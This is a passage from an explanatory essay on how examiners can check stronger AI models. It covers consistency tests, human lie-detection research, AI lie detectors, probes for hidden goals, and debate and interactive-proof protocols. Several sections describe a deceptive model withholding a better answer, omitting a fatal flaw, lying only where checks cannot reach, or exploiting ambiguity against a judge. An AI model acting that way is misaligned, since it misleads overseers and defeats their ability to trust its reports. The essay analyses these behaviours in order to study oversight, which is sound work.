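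*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) provides figures for more recent models. The four models acted as agents, meaning they took a series of actions with software tools instead of answering at once. They could search for documents, read one, or finish with an answer. Each model attempted 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from a collection called HotpotQA and required facts from more than one document.

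Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed no more than two different sequences of actions. This allows a pass factor to be calculated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 81.5% of the time overall and 86.4% of the time on questions where it was consistent. Dividing the odds in the second case by the odds in the first gives

(0.864/0.136) / (0.815/0.185) ≈ 1.4.

Mehta also reports how often the models were right when three runs gave the same answer, regardless of the actions that led to it. The table shows both tests.

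| Model | Right overall | Right when actions were consistent | Pass factor | Right when three answers agreed | Pass factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 2.5 | 73.4% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 1.7 | 87.2% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1.6 | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 1.4 | 87.8% | 1.6 |

With the test based on actions, the pass factor falls as accuracy rises, much as in the invented example. Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude start nine points apart and end within a point of each other. With the test based on answers, three of the models follow the same pattern, but Gemini is a clear exception. Its three answers agreed on 65% of the questions, but it was hardly more accurate on those than overall. The value of a pass can therefore depend on what the examiner compares, even for the same model and questions.

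Among the majority answers from the ten runs, 61% of Claude's errors came with consistent actions, compared with 25% of Llama's. By the formula for the ceiling, consistent actions could multiply the odds that a majority answer is correct by at most about 1.6 for Claude and 4 for Llama.

Llama gets nowhere near its limit, because its actions varied even when it was right. Only about 32% of its correct majority answers came with consistent actions, compared with 81% of Claude's. The pass factor for a majority answer is then 0.32/0.25 for Llama and 0.81/0.61 for Claude, or about 1.3 for both. Llama fails the test too often when it is right, and Claude passes it too often when it is wrong. (The table gives slightly higher figures for these two models because it starts from the accuracy of a single run, not of the majority.)

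The four models come from four companies and differ in much more than ability, so comparing them can't show what would happen if one of them improved. Easy questions also tend to produce both consistent actions and right answers. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, consistency still correlated with correctness for three models, but for Claude the correlation was 0.01. That may be because Claude got so many questions right that there was little variation in correctness left to explain. It could also mean that an examiner who already knows how hard a question is would learn almost nothing from Claude's consistency.

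The scoring was unreliable on the hardest questions. On 36 questions that the models mostly got wrong, there were 61 cases in which a model acted consistently, and the scoring marked 52 of them as errors. A single annotator estimated that about 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". After correcting for this, about 60% of the 61 cases were still errors.

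### Consistent models and medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* examines whether more consistent models are also safer. Its tests cover ten models and 491 concepts, and require a model to judge whether something it wrote earlier has the required property. For instance, a model may write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and later have to recognise that the explanation is incomplete.

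The study then compares the models' consistency on medical concepts with how many physician-confirmed mistakes from realistic clinical cases they reproduce. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the study adjusted for their accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%.

Consistency here is scored from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). In the fitted statistical model, a 0.2 increase in consistency goes with about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. This relation holds between models, but when the study compared concepts within the same model, the odds rose by only about 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66).

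This second result matters more to an examiner who is questioning only one model. On this evidence, she can't use consistency to judge which subjects to worry about. If the model is very consistent about when a patient needs urgent care and less consistent about drug interactions, she can't conclude that it is either safer or more dangerous on the first subject.

The result between models is also less secure than it may look, because its 440 combinations of model and concept come from at most ten models. A calculation that allows for this still finds a relation (p = 0.036), but with much more uncertainty. The relation also weakened considerably when the study left out the test about incomplete explanations, one of its twelve tests.

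A tendency to say yes could explain part of it. A model that approves of almost anything will agree that its own output has the required property, which makes it look consistent on many of the tests. It might also approve incomplete medical advice. By its own account, the study has not fully separated this tendency from real consistency. Because it only observed existing models, it also doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

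### What reasoning and scale do to errors

A problem with comparing different models is that they differ in many ways at once. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this by comparing a model with itself. Qwen3 models can answer directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, using the same parameters in both cases. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five sets of mathematics, science and general exam questions, collecting eight answers to each question.

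He measured how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. This is close to what an examiner needs to know, since she will see no conflict if she asks twice and gets the same wrong answer. With reasoning switched on, the probability of a match rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of about 37% to about 53%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

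Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so their remaining errors came from harder questions, which could distort the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model had made at least two errors in each mode. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. The ten original comparisons cover only two sizes of one model family, so they are not independent confirmations.

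At the same time, the share of questions on which a model got fewer than half of its answers right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The model was therefore mostly wrong on 2.7 times fewer questions, but its wrong answers matched about 1.4 times as often. Repeated errors probably became rarer overall, even though they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. That is better than in the invented example, where the number of repeated errors stayed level, but the pass still becomes somewhat less able to expose an error.

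Other warning signs can also change meaning. When the smaller model assigned a high probability to its own answer, that was a sign the answer was right if reasoning was off, but a sign it was wrong if reasoning was on.

In Ding's main experiment, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was slightly less accurate. Students on a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from each model on the same items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, compared with 62% for the smaller model. On the questions where each model reached that level of agreement, GPT-4.1 was still wrong 48% of the time and the smaller model 36% of the time. If 80% agreement counts as a pass, the pass factor is about 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 for the smaller model.

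Ding found a similar difference between two newer models in a small check of 48 questions, each answered ten times. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger model was again more consistent but not more accurate. None of these models is the latest in its line. Some GPQA questions also have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, which makes a model look confidently wrong when it isn't.

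But reasoning does not always make a pass less informative. When the students asked GPT-4.1 mini to write out its steps, its accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, and the share of errors among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. The pass factor rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. This doesn't contradict Althoubi, who looked at how often wrong answers match. The pass factor also depends on how often right answers match, and written steps may make those more consistent. Ding considers agreement only a marginally better signal when the model writes out its steps.

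Ding's experiment also shows that an answer can stay the same when a question is repeated but change under cross-examination. He shuffled the four options in 48 questions and asked again, 50 times for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and the smaller model's did for 35%. Some answers that looked settled depended on an option's position in the list, which repeating the question in the same form would never reveal. Shuffling can also change correct answers, so a change is only a reason to look further.

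### A dispute about the hardest questions

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that would be more encouraging for an examiner. It divides a model's error into bias, which repeats from one answer to the next, and variance, which changes, and measures what share of the error is variance. In the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, this share was larger on questions that took more reasoning. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning than usual also had more variable errors, although they were about as accurate as the rest.

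In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, which fits what Tan and colleagues found. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were less consistent, but Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. If it is real, asking a strong model the same question again would be best at exposing errors on hard questions, where the examiner most needs help.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to how this study measures inconsistency. In its multiple-choice tests, if a model's most common answer to a question is right, the measure treats nearly all of its error on that question as variance. Suppose one model gives the right answer to every question eight times out of nine, and another gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine. The first gets the maximum inconsistency score, 1.000, while the second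 gets 0.125. A model's inconsistency score can therefore go up simply because it gets more questions right.

They also used simpler measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of a large set of exam questions, these measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families they examined. By these measures, larger models contradict themselves less, as the chess engine Leela did when it searched further.

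The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure how inconsistent a model is. An examiner wants to know how to interpret an unchanged answer. If the same two models each have only one right and one wrong answer to choose from, they disagree with themselves equally often. But when asked twice, the first model repeats a right answer eight times out of nine and a wrong one once in nine, so its pass factor is 8. For the second model, these figures are reversed and the factor is 1/8.

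Hägele and colleagues' measure distinguishes these two models, but measures that ignore which answer is right, such as how often two answers disagree, can't. Graham and colleagues also counted how often a model wrongly answers questions it usually gets right. That count distinguishes the two models, but it leaves out the questions a model usually gets wrong, where an examiner is most likely to see the same error twice. So the reanalysis shows that larger models change their answers less, but it doesn't show whether repeating a question has become a better or worse way to catch the errors they still make.

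Current models rarely seem to contradict themselves when asked the same question again. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and collected 20 answers to each question from each model. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Most of the questions concerned values, high-stakes advice or the model itself, and the researchers chose them to be clear and to leave little room for indifference. Harder questions of fact would probably produce more disagreement. The test measured only whether the answers were compatible, so a model could do well by giving the same wrong answer every time.

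Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour were much less consistent. When asked 20 times who it was, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for dangerous ones. If questioning exposes them easily, that may be because the training made them erratic, and a more coherent model with the same aims might be harder to expose.

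### A field the examiner cannot score

In the invented example, the strongest model made five errors in 100 claims and repeated all five, so every claim passed. Suppose the examiner now uses this model in a field where she can't ask anyone who knows the answers. Only 30 of its 100 claims there are true, but it repeats the 70 false ones just as consistently, so every claim passes again. She sees the same result in both fields, although 95% of the claims are true in one and 30% in the other.

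Only a track record in the second field would reveal the difference, and she has no way to compile one. The first effect of a better model is that its claims are more likely to be true to begin with. This effect may therefore be large but invisible to her in the field where she wants to rely on the model.

A model's accuracy in one field may not carry over to another. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the science questions but only 17% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Using the science figure to predict the model's accuracy on the AIME would have given an estimate almost three times too high.

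In that case the examiner would have had some warning, because the model's average agreement with itself was 89% on the science questions and 46% on the mathematics problems. A drop in agreement can be a sign that a model is less sure than usual. High agreement is a less reliable sign that its answers are correct, since nearly half of the model's answers to the science questions were wrong despite the high agreement.

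## A model that hides what it knows

The repeated errors in those measurements were presumably honest mistakes, whereas a deceptive model has a better answer and withholds it. Many people believe that lying is harder than telling the truth, so the deception might seem to help the examiner.

An honest witness to a burglary describes a real event, so the true answers fit together however many questions the examiner asks. A liar has to invent answers that fit everything he has already said and everything the examiner might know. If she keeps asking, the argument goes, he should eventually contradict himself.

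Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, in *Outsmarting the Liars*, give six reasons why lying takes more effort than telling the truth. Liars have to invent a plausible story and remember what they told whom. They also control their own behaviour, watch the interviewer for signs of disbelief, remind themselves to play their part and suppress the truth. Finally, a lie has to be deliberate, while the truth often comes to mind automatically.

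Most of these reasons apply poorly to a language model. It has no face to control, and its earlier answers in a conversation are normally part of its input, so it doesn't have to memorise them. It clearly still has to invent answers that fit. This helps the examiner only if inventing them is hard enough to cause errors, the model can't do it in advance, and she recognises the errors.

### How consistent human liars are

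Psychologists have tested the argument on people for decades, with disappointing results. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports g, the gap between the average consistency of truth-tellers and liars, measured in standard deviations. The last column shows the chance that a random truth-teller is more consistent than a random liar, calculated from g by assuming that consistency follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

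| What is compared | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The clearest failure was in comparing statements made at different times. The data were almost ten times as likely if liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent as they would be if their consistency differed.

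One explanation is that liars repeat a prepared story, whereas truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, a little differently. In 1994 Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to a zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. When the researchers interviewed everyone separately, the two members of a lying pair agreed with each other more than the two members of a truthful pair did. An honest language model is at a similar disadvantage, because chance and changes in a question's wording alter some of its correct answers.

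Liars are much easier to catch when the interviewer has independent evidence. Suppose the police have camera footage of a suspect's car. The interviewer asks what he did on Sunday afternoon, then whether anyone drove his car, and mentions the footage only afterwards. An innocent suspect will probably say that he drove it, while a guilty one tends to avoid the subject or deny driving, and a denial contradicts the footage. Vrij and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and others in which interviewers trained in this technique judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, and untrained interviewers 56.1%. If each group was equally accurate about liars and truth-tellers, the pass factors were about 5.8 and 1.3.

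An examiner who knows even one relevant fact should therefore get the model's answer before she reveals that fact. But this works because she can check the answer independently, and the argument about the difficulty of lying was supposed to help her without such a check.

### Questions the liar did not expect

If liars stay consistent by preparing, surprising questions should make it harder for them to do so. Vrij, Leal and colleagues tested this with pairs of people in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), an earlier article with the same main title. Some pairs had lunch together in a restaurant, and the others only pretended they had. All had time to prepare before the researchers interviewed each person alone.

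The interviewer began with questions the liars could expect, such as what they did in the restaurant. The answers did not distinguish the lying pairs from the truthful ones. The interviewer then asked who finished eating first and where the nearest diners sat, and requested a sketch of the restaurant. The lying pairs' sketches and answers about positions matched less well than the truthful pairs' did. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a literature review, the unexpected questions correctly classified between 60% and 80% of liars and truth-tellers. That corresponds to a pass factor between 1.5 and 4, again if accuracy was the same for both groups.

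The researchers made these classifications by comparing the answers afterwards. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether interviewers could notice the difference themselves. Sixty students carried out an errand on a university campus and sixty others pretended to have done so. Ten interviewers each saw twelve students and had to decide who was lying. The table gives the share of students they believed and the resulting pass factor.

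| Type of question | Truth-tellers believed | Liars believed | Pass factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 75% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Unexpected, about planning the errand | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 75% | 45% | 1.7 |

Each percentage comes from only 20 interviews, and even the accuracy in the last row was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.06). The students' ratings are a more direct problem for the argument, because unexpected questions made the interviews harder by about the same amount for liars and truth-tellers, although liars found the interviews harder overall.

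People who read transcripts of the interviews did better when the questions were unexpected. Parkhouse and Ormerod also cite a reanalysis of earlier studies in which statistical comparison of transcripts classified 78% of cases correctly, compared with 62% for human judgment. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone questioning a language model, who has a complete transcript and can compare the answers systematically.

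Other results are negative. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a network computer and truth-tellers planned to install a presentation program. Neither human coders nor software found a difference in plausibility or detail between the two groups' answers. The experiment did not test for contradictions, so it is stronger evidence against unexpected questions in general than against cross-examination.

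The human experiments are also artificial in the same way as many experiments on models, because the liars lie on the researchers' instructions and nothing serious happens if they fail.

### When the liar is more capable than the examiner

*The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times* shows how much the difficulty of lying depends on the liar. Some participants memorised a false identity card and then responded to 78 yes-or-no statements, 40 of them unexpected. The unexpected statements followed from the card but were not on it, such as the star sign for a date of birth or the postcode of a town. People know these things about themselves, but someone who has memorised a false identity has to work them out.

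A language model can work out the star sign for a false birth date, or recall the postcode for a false address, without visible difficulty. Other consequences of a false claim may still be hard for it to derive, but asking about them helps the examiner only if she can judge the answers. If the model reasons much better than she does, most questions that are hard for it will also be too hard for her. The exceptions are questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

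Honesty can also take effort. The witness to the burglary saw what happened, but a model that claims to have proved a new theorem has to work out the consequences whether or not it is lying. In the simplest cases, such as the machine that triples numbers instead of multiplying them by seven, giving a false answer takes no more work than giving an honest one.

The argument also assumes that the liar cannot foresee the questions. Vrij and colleagues say that asking unanticipated questions should be immune to countermeasures, because a liar has not prepared for them. This is true by definition, but the examiner still has to find such questions. Parkhouse and Ormerod only partly managed this with students, who rated the supposedly expected questions 4.1 on average and the unexpected ones 5.4, on a scale from 1 (completely expected) to 7 (completely unexpected). A model trained on interview guides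 and millions of conversations may be harder to surprise. It also doesn't need to foresee the questions if it can invent fitting answers as it goes along.

Finally, a model could lie only about things the examiner can't check. It would then pass all her checks and seem reliable.

### Whether a liar can prepare for every question

Even a liar with foresight can't prepare answers to every possible question, because the number of questions grows much faster than the number of facts in a story. In a story with 100 events, the examiner could ask about the order of 4,950 pairs of events or 161,700 groups of three. A liar who memorised the order of 5,000 groups of three would have covered only about 3% of them.

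This works against a liar who memorises answers, but not against one who invents a single story and derives his answers from it. If he gives each of the 100 events a time, those 100 times determine the order of every pair and every group of three, so he can answer the examiner's many additional questions about order without inventing anything more.

She can instead ask about something his story leaves open, such as the weather during the fortieth event. He then has to add to the story, but he can add anything that fits his earlier answers and doesn't conflict with anything she can find out. He usually has many options for private events like a lunch.

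The reply is stronger in mathematics, where a claim that is provably false always conflicts with something true. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is prime, although in other circumstances it would say that 8,051 is 83 times 97. The examiner can expose the lie by multiplying those two numbers, but she has to think of them first. If she tries the primes in order, she has to try 22 others before 83. If the model lies about the product of two four-digit primes, very few of the endless questions she could ask about it would expose the lie, and she may have to try more than a thousand primes.

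The number of possible questions matters less than the share of them that would expose the lie. If each question the examiner asks has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, 100 questions will expose it about 63% of the time. Lies that none of her questions can expose will go undetected however many she asks, and they lower the maximum pass factor.

### Lie detection with unrelated questions

A liar who never contradicts himself might still give himself away in other ways. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, looked for signs of lying in a model's answers to questions unrelated to the lie. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary conditions.

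Direct questions worked badly. GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of its answers to follow-up questions, and it never admitted lying when asked "Did you just lie?" The researchers therefore wrote 48 fixed yes-or-no questions: 24 about lying (such as whether it is ever wrong to lie), 10 factual, and 14 ambiguous or meaningless. They asked each question immediately after the suspected lie, resetting the conversation to that point each time so that no answer could influence another. A simple statistical formula, fitted to examples of lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, used the answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied.

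The next table shows how well each group of questions separated lies from honest answers, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Kind of lie | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has instructions to lie | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| It has instructions to lie about one topic only | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| It plays a role in which lying helps it reach a goal | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
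| It agrees with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The detector is almost perfect in the first row, but that is the easiest case, because a model instructed to lie often answers the follow-up questions falsely too. In the third row, the model plays a salesperson with a quota who has to sell dogs from an unhealthy breed. The factual questions detected its lies hardly better than chance, because lying to reach a goal did not change its answers about unrelated facts. A deceptive model that lies about one important claim is probably more like this salesperson than like a model that lies about everything.

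Pacchiardi and colleagues got better results by using the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its answers. On the role-playing lies, the score for the ambiguous questions rose from 0.62 to 0.81. An examiner often can't see these probabilities, though she might estimate them by asking each question many times.

The detector seems to pick up a tendency to lie again. Its predictions correlated strongly (between 0.84 and 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, so it can miss a model that lies once and then answers honestly. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and the researchers expected more capable liars to give less suspicious answers to the questions about lying. They showed that lying can leave traces in unrelated answers, but not that it does so in current models.

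### Asking again without the pressure

Each time Pacchiardi and colleagues reset the conversation, they left the lie in it. An examiner can also start a new conversation that contains neither the lie nor any reason to tell it. Suppose a model helping a company with a safety report writes that a chemical is harmless. The examiner opens a new conversation, doesn't mention the company or the report, and asks what is known about the chemical's toxicity. If the model describes serious risks, she has found a contradiction that further questions in the first conversation might never have revealed.

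*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison, called neutral elicitation, as one way to establish what a model believes. Suppose a model gives a false answer under pressure to do so. The researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. If the model is now very likely to give the opposite answer, they treat that answer as its belief, provided that no other pressure has replaced the first.

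That last condition matters to an examiner because a question that hints at the answer she expects also puts pressure on the model. Even if the answers still differ when she repeats both questions, this shows only that the situation affected them. She may still not know which answer is true, or whether the change counts as a lie.

The method fails if she can't remove the pressure. A goal acquired in training is present in every new conversation and in every isolated copy of the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one was lying, but their visible answers were the same, so comparing them could not show which. A probe that read the models' activations told the two apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but this is a different source of evidence from the models' answers and requires access to the model's internals.

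### True answers that leave something out

A model can deceive its examiner by leaving things out, without saying anything false. Suppose the examiner asks a model about the weaknesses of its proof. It describes two small gaps that are easy to repair and omits a fatal one that it would point out if someone else had written the proof. True statements can't contradict each other, so a test for contradictions can't detect the omission, however many true answers the examiner collects.

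Omissions can be revealing to someone who knows what a complete answer should contain. In another experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, 31 people collected a device from an agent. The researchers then asked them to sketch where this had happened, and the liars had to pretend it was somewhere else. Of the 15 truth-tellers, 12 drew the agent, compared with 2 of the 16 liars. The researchers could interpret a missing figure because they knew someone must have handed over the device. An examiner who can't judge a proof doesn't know what is missing from a list of its weaknesses.

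She can respond with questions that leave no room for omission. If she asks whether the model has listed every serious error it knows of, it has to disclose the fatal gap, refuse to answer or say something false. She can also go through a 40-step proof and ask about each step. If the model lies about the step with the gap, she may not notice, but it has made a definite false statement that a later check could expose. Vrij and colleagues note that "I don't know" sounds suspicious when a person says it about a central part of an event. It is much less suspicious from a model working at the limit of its abilities, because it may well be true.

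The examiner can also start a new conversation, present the proof without saying where it came from, and ask for its most serious error. If the model names a gap that it left out before, its two answers don't contradict each other, but she now knows what to ask about. This doesn't prove that the model was hiding the gap, since it may have noticed it only when she asked it to look for errors.

Reading a model's activations doesn't automatically solve this problem either. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements the model believes are false, and explicitly excluded statements that are true but misleading.

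### Why a lie test misses honest mistakes

Every method in this section for detecting lies depends on a difference between what the model says and what it would say in other circumstances. An honest mistake produces no such difference. If the model believes that the chemical is harmless, it will probably say so in the neutral conversation too.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this by taking models that were answering truthfully, replacing their correct answers with wrong ones, and then asking the usual follow-up questions. The detector still gave a low probability of lying. A lie detector should do this, but an examiner therefore can't treat a low probability of lying as evidence that the model isn't mistaken.

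Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true, 25 are honest mistakes and 5 are lies. A perfect lie detector would remove the 5 lies and pass the other 95 claims, of which about 74% are true. The detector's pass factor is 1.2. If 5 of the claims were mistakes and 25 were lies, about 93% of those that passed would be true, and the pass factor would be 6. The same detector has a pass factor five times as high in the second case, and the examiner usually doesn't know which case she is in.

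## How a weak examiner can check a stronger model in theory

A lie detector misses honest mistakes, and repeating a question misses errors that a model makes every time. For certain claims, computer scientists have found a method of questioning, called an interactive proof, that catches both lies and honest mistakes. A weak examiner questions a powerful prover, which corresponds to the model being examined. If the claim is true, a prover that answers correctly will convince the examiner. If the claim is false, no prover can convince her except by rare luck, however much it knows.

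### Catching a false sum with one calculation

The standard example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990. It tests a claim about what a formula's values add up to when each variable can be 0 or 1. Take arithmetic modulo 101 again, and the formula

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁.

Its four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the correct sum is 3. The prover claims it is 4. The examiner could add four numbers herself, but a formula with 50 variables would have about 10¹⁵ values, so she needs a method that avoids adding them up.

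She first asks the prover to sum g over the second variable, leaving the first as X. The correct answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 3X. If the prover sent that, she would add its values at X = 0 and X = 1, get 0 + 3 = 3, and see that this contradicts the claimed sum of 4. So the prover sends 2X + 1 instead, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 and passes her test.

She now picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and puts it into the prover's answer, which gives 21. The correct value is 30, so the prover has to defend a new false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 21.

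She asks for the formula with the first variable set to 10 and the second left open. The correct answer, 10X + 10, would give 10 + 20 = 30 and expose the lie. The prover instead sends X + 10, which gives 10 + 11 = 21 and passes again.

So far, the prover's answers have all been consistent with each other. The examiner picks a second random number, say 7, and works out a value of g herself for the first time. She gets g(10, 7) = 70 + 10 = 80, but the prover's last formula gives 17, so the claim is false.

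The prover could have escaped detection only by luck, because two different straight lines meet in at most one point. The lines 2X + 1 and 3X meet at X = 1, so if the examiner's first random number had been 1, the prover would have had a true claim to defend and could have answered honestly from then on. The lines X + 10 and 10X + 10 meet at X = 0, which gives the prover one more chance. Its total probability of escape is therefore at most 2 in 101. A true claim always passes, so the pass factor is at least 50. A larger prime raises this factor. With 50 variables, none raised to a power above 1, and a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance of escape is below 1 in 10¹⁶.

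The final calculation is essential. Without it, the prover could pass every time, and the consistency tests would have a pass factor of 1.

The random numbers matter just as much, because a model that predicts the questions can defeat even this method. Suppose the prover knew in advance that the examiner would pick 10. It could send 88X + 59, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 59 + 147 = 206, or 4 modulo 101, as her test requires. Its value at 10 is 939, or 30 modulo 101, which is correct. The prover could then answer honestly, and her final calculation would find nothing wrong.

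The method also depends on the claim's structure. The examiner can insist on straight lines because g has no squares or higher powers. If she accepted any list of 101 values, the prover could send the correct values of 3X except at 0, where it would send 1 instead of 0. Her test would give 1 + 3 = 4, and she would notice the change only if she happened to pick 0. A prover that has to send a straight line can't change one value without changing nearly all the others, so a randomly chosen point will almost certainly reveal the change.

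Under these conditions, if the model's answers are coherent and pass one independent check, the examiner can be almost certain that a claim is true, even though she could never have worked out the answer herself.

### Why isolated copies add power

An examiner can check even more if she can question isolated copies of the model, separate runs with no access to each other's questions or answers. Computer scientists study this idea as multi-prover proofs.

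Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another. Suppose a model claims that three colours are enough to colour them so that no two neighbours match. This is false because each country needs its own colour. On such a small map the examiner could ask for all four colours, but on a map with millions of regions she would want to ask about only two. If she asks one model about two neighbours, it can answer "red" and "blue" whichever two she picks.

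Now she asks each of two isolated copies for the colour of one country, choosing the two countries independently at random. The colours must match if she chose the same country twice and differ otherwise. Since neither copy knows the other's question, each can only follow a plan that fixes a colour for every country. With three colours for four countries, any plan must give at least two countries the same colour. Of the 16 equally likely pairs of questions, at least 2 therefore produce a contradiction, whatever plans the copies follow. The false claim survives one round at most 7/8 of the time, and 35 rounds less than 1% of the time.

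The method only requires that neither copy can adjust its answer to the question the other receives. The copies don't have to be independent witnesses, and they are far from it, because they share all their training and can agree on their plans beforehand.

It works here because the claim is that a consistent colouring exists, so if the claim is false, some of the model's answers must conflict. The examiner also has the map and can see which countries touch. Isolation helps much less when the answers supporting a false claim are consistent with each other. For example, every isolated copy of the machine that multiplies by three instead of seven returns the same wrong products.

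In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano propose using isolated copies to catch debaters who exploit ambiguity. Their 2020 report describes experiments in which two debaters defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited it. For debates between models, they suggest saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can then ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. The dishonest debater has to either settle the details in advance, which gives its opponent a definite claim to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

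In theory, this makes debate much more powerful. Debate without isolated copies can settle any question that a computer could answer using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. Adding isolated copies lets it also settle claims whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### A rival who points to one step

The sum-check protocol needs an exact formula, whereas many claims depend partly on someone's judgment. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that an interactive proof can check any computation that needs only polynomial memory. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this theorem does not hold for computations that use a "black box", such as human judgment, which gives answers without showing how they were reached. Their solution is to add a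 rival model.

Suppose a model claims that 1,024 receipts add up to 50,310 euros, and writes down the running total after each one. A rival does the sum too and objects to line 613, where the model added 45 to 30,200 and wrote 30,254. The examiner only has to check that one addition. If the final total is wrong, at least one line is wrong, so a competent and honest rival can always find one. If a dishonest rival objects to a correct line, the same check shows that the objection is wrong.

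In the general protocol, one debater writes out a computation of T steps, and its rival names one step. The examiner checks only that step, using the earlier entries it depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this debate with cross-examination. They define cross-examination as questioning copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, and let the examiner read only selected parts of what the debaters write.

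The examiner's work grows in proportion to l log T, where T is the number of steps in the computation and l is the length of a question that calls for human judgment. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, and for a billion it is about 30. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, which is little more than carrying out the computation once.

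In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits if a computation consists of s simple logic operations. She reads log₂ s bits to find out which operation the rival objects to, one bit for its result and two for its inputs. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

They also prove that she can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she must read at least log₂ n bits. Even a judge who chooses bits at random, and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time, must read at least log₂ n − 3. For an input of a million bits, the first limit is about 20. The researchers say that about 20 bits are also enough, however complex the problem is, but their formula gives 43 if checking the debate takes n² operations. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million. The result assumes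 debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether it holds without that assumption.

The 2023 protocol doesn't need unlimited computing power, but it has other requirements. The debater must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. The rival must be honest whenever the claim is false, and able to find a faulty step. If both models make the same mistake, nobody objects and the false claim passes. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments accurately, and the examiner must judge the disputed step correctly.

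People don't always give the same judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse judgments that vary. For each step, the debater states how likely a particular judgment is. If the rival disputes the figure, the examiner collects many judgments and compares their frequency with it. The number she needs depends on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is: if no judgment's probability changes by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability changes by at most K times that amount. The number of judgments grows with K², but not with the length of the computation. The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and the majority result of repeated debates is more reliable.

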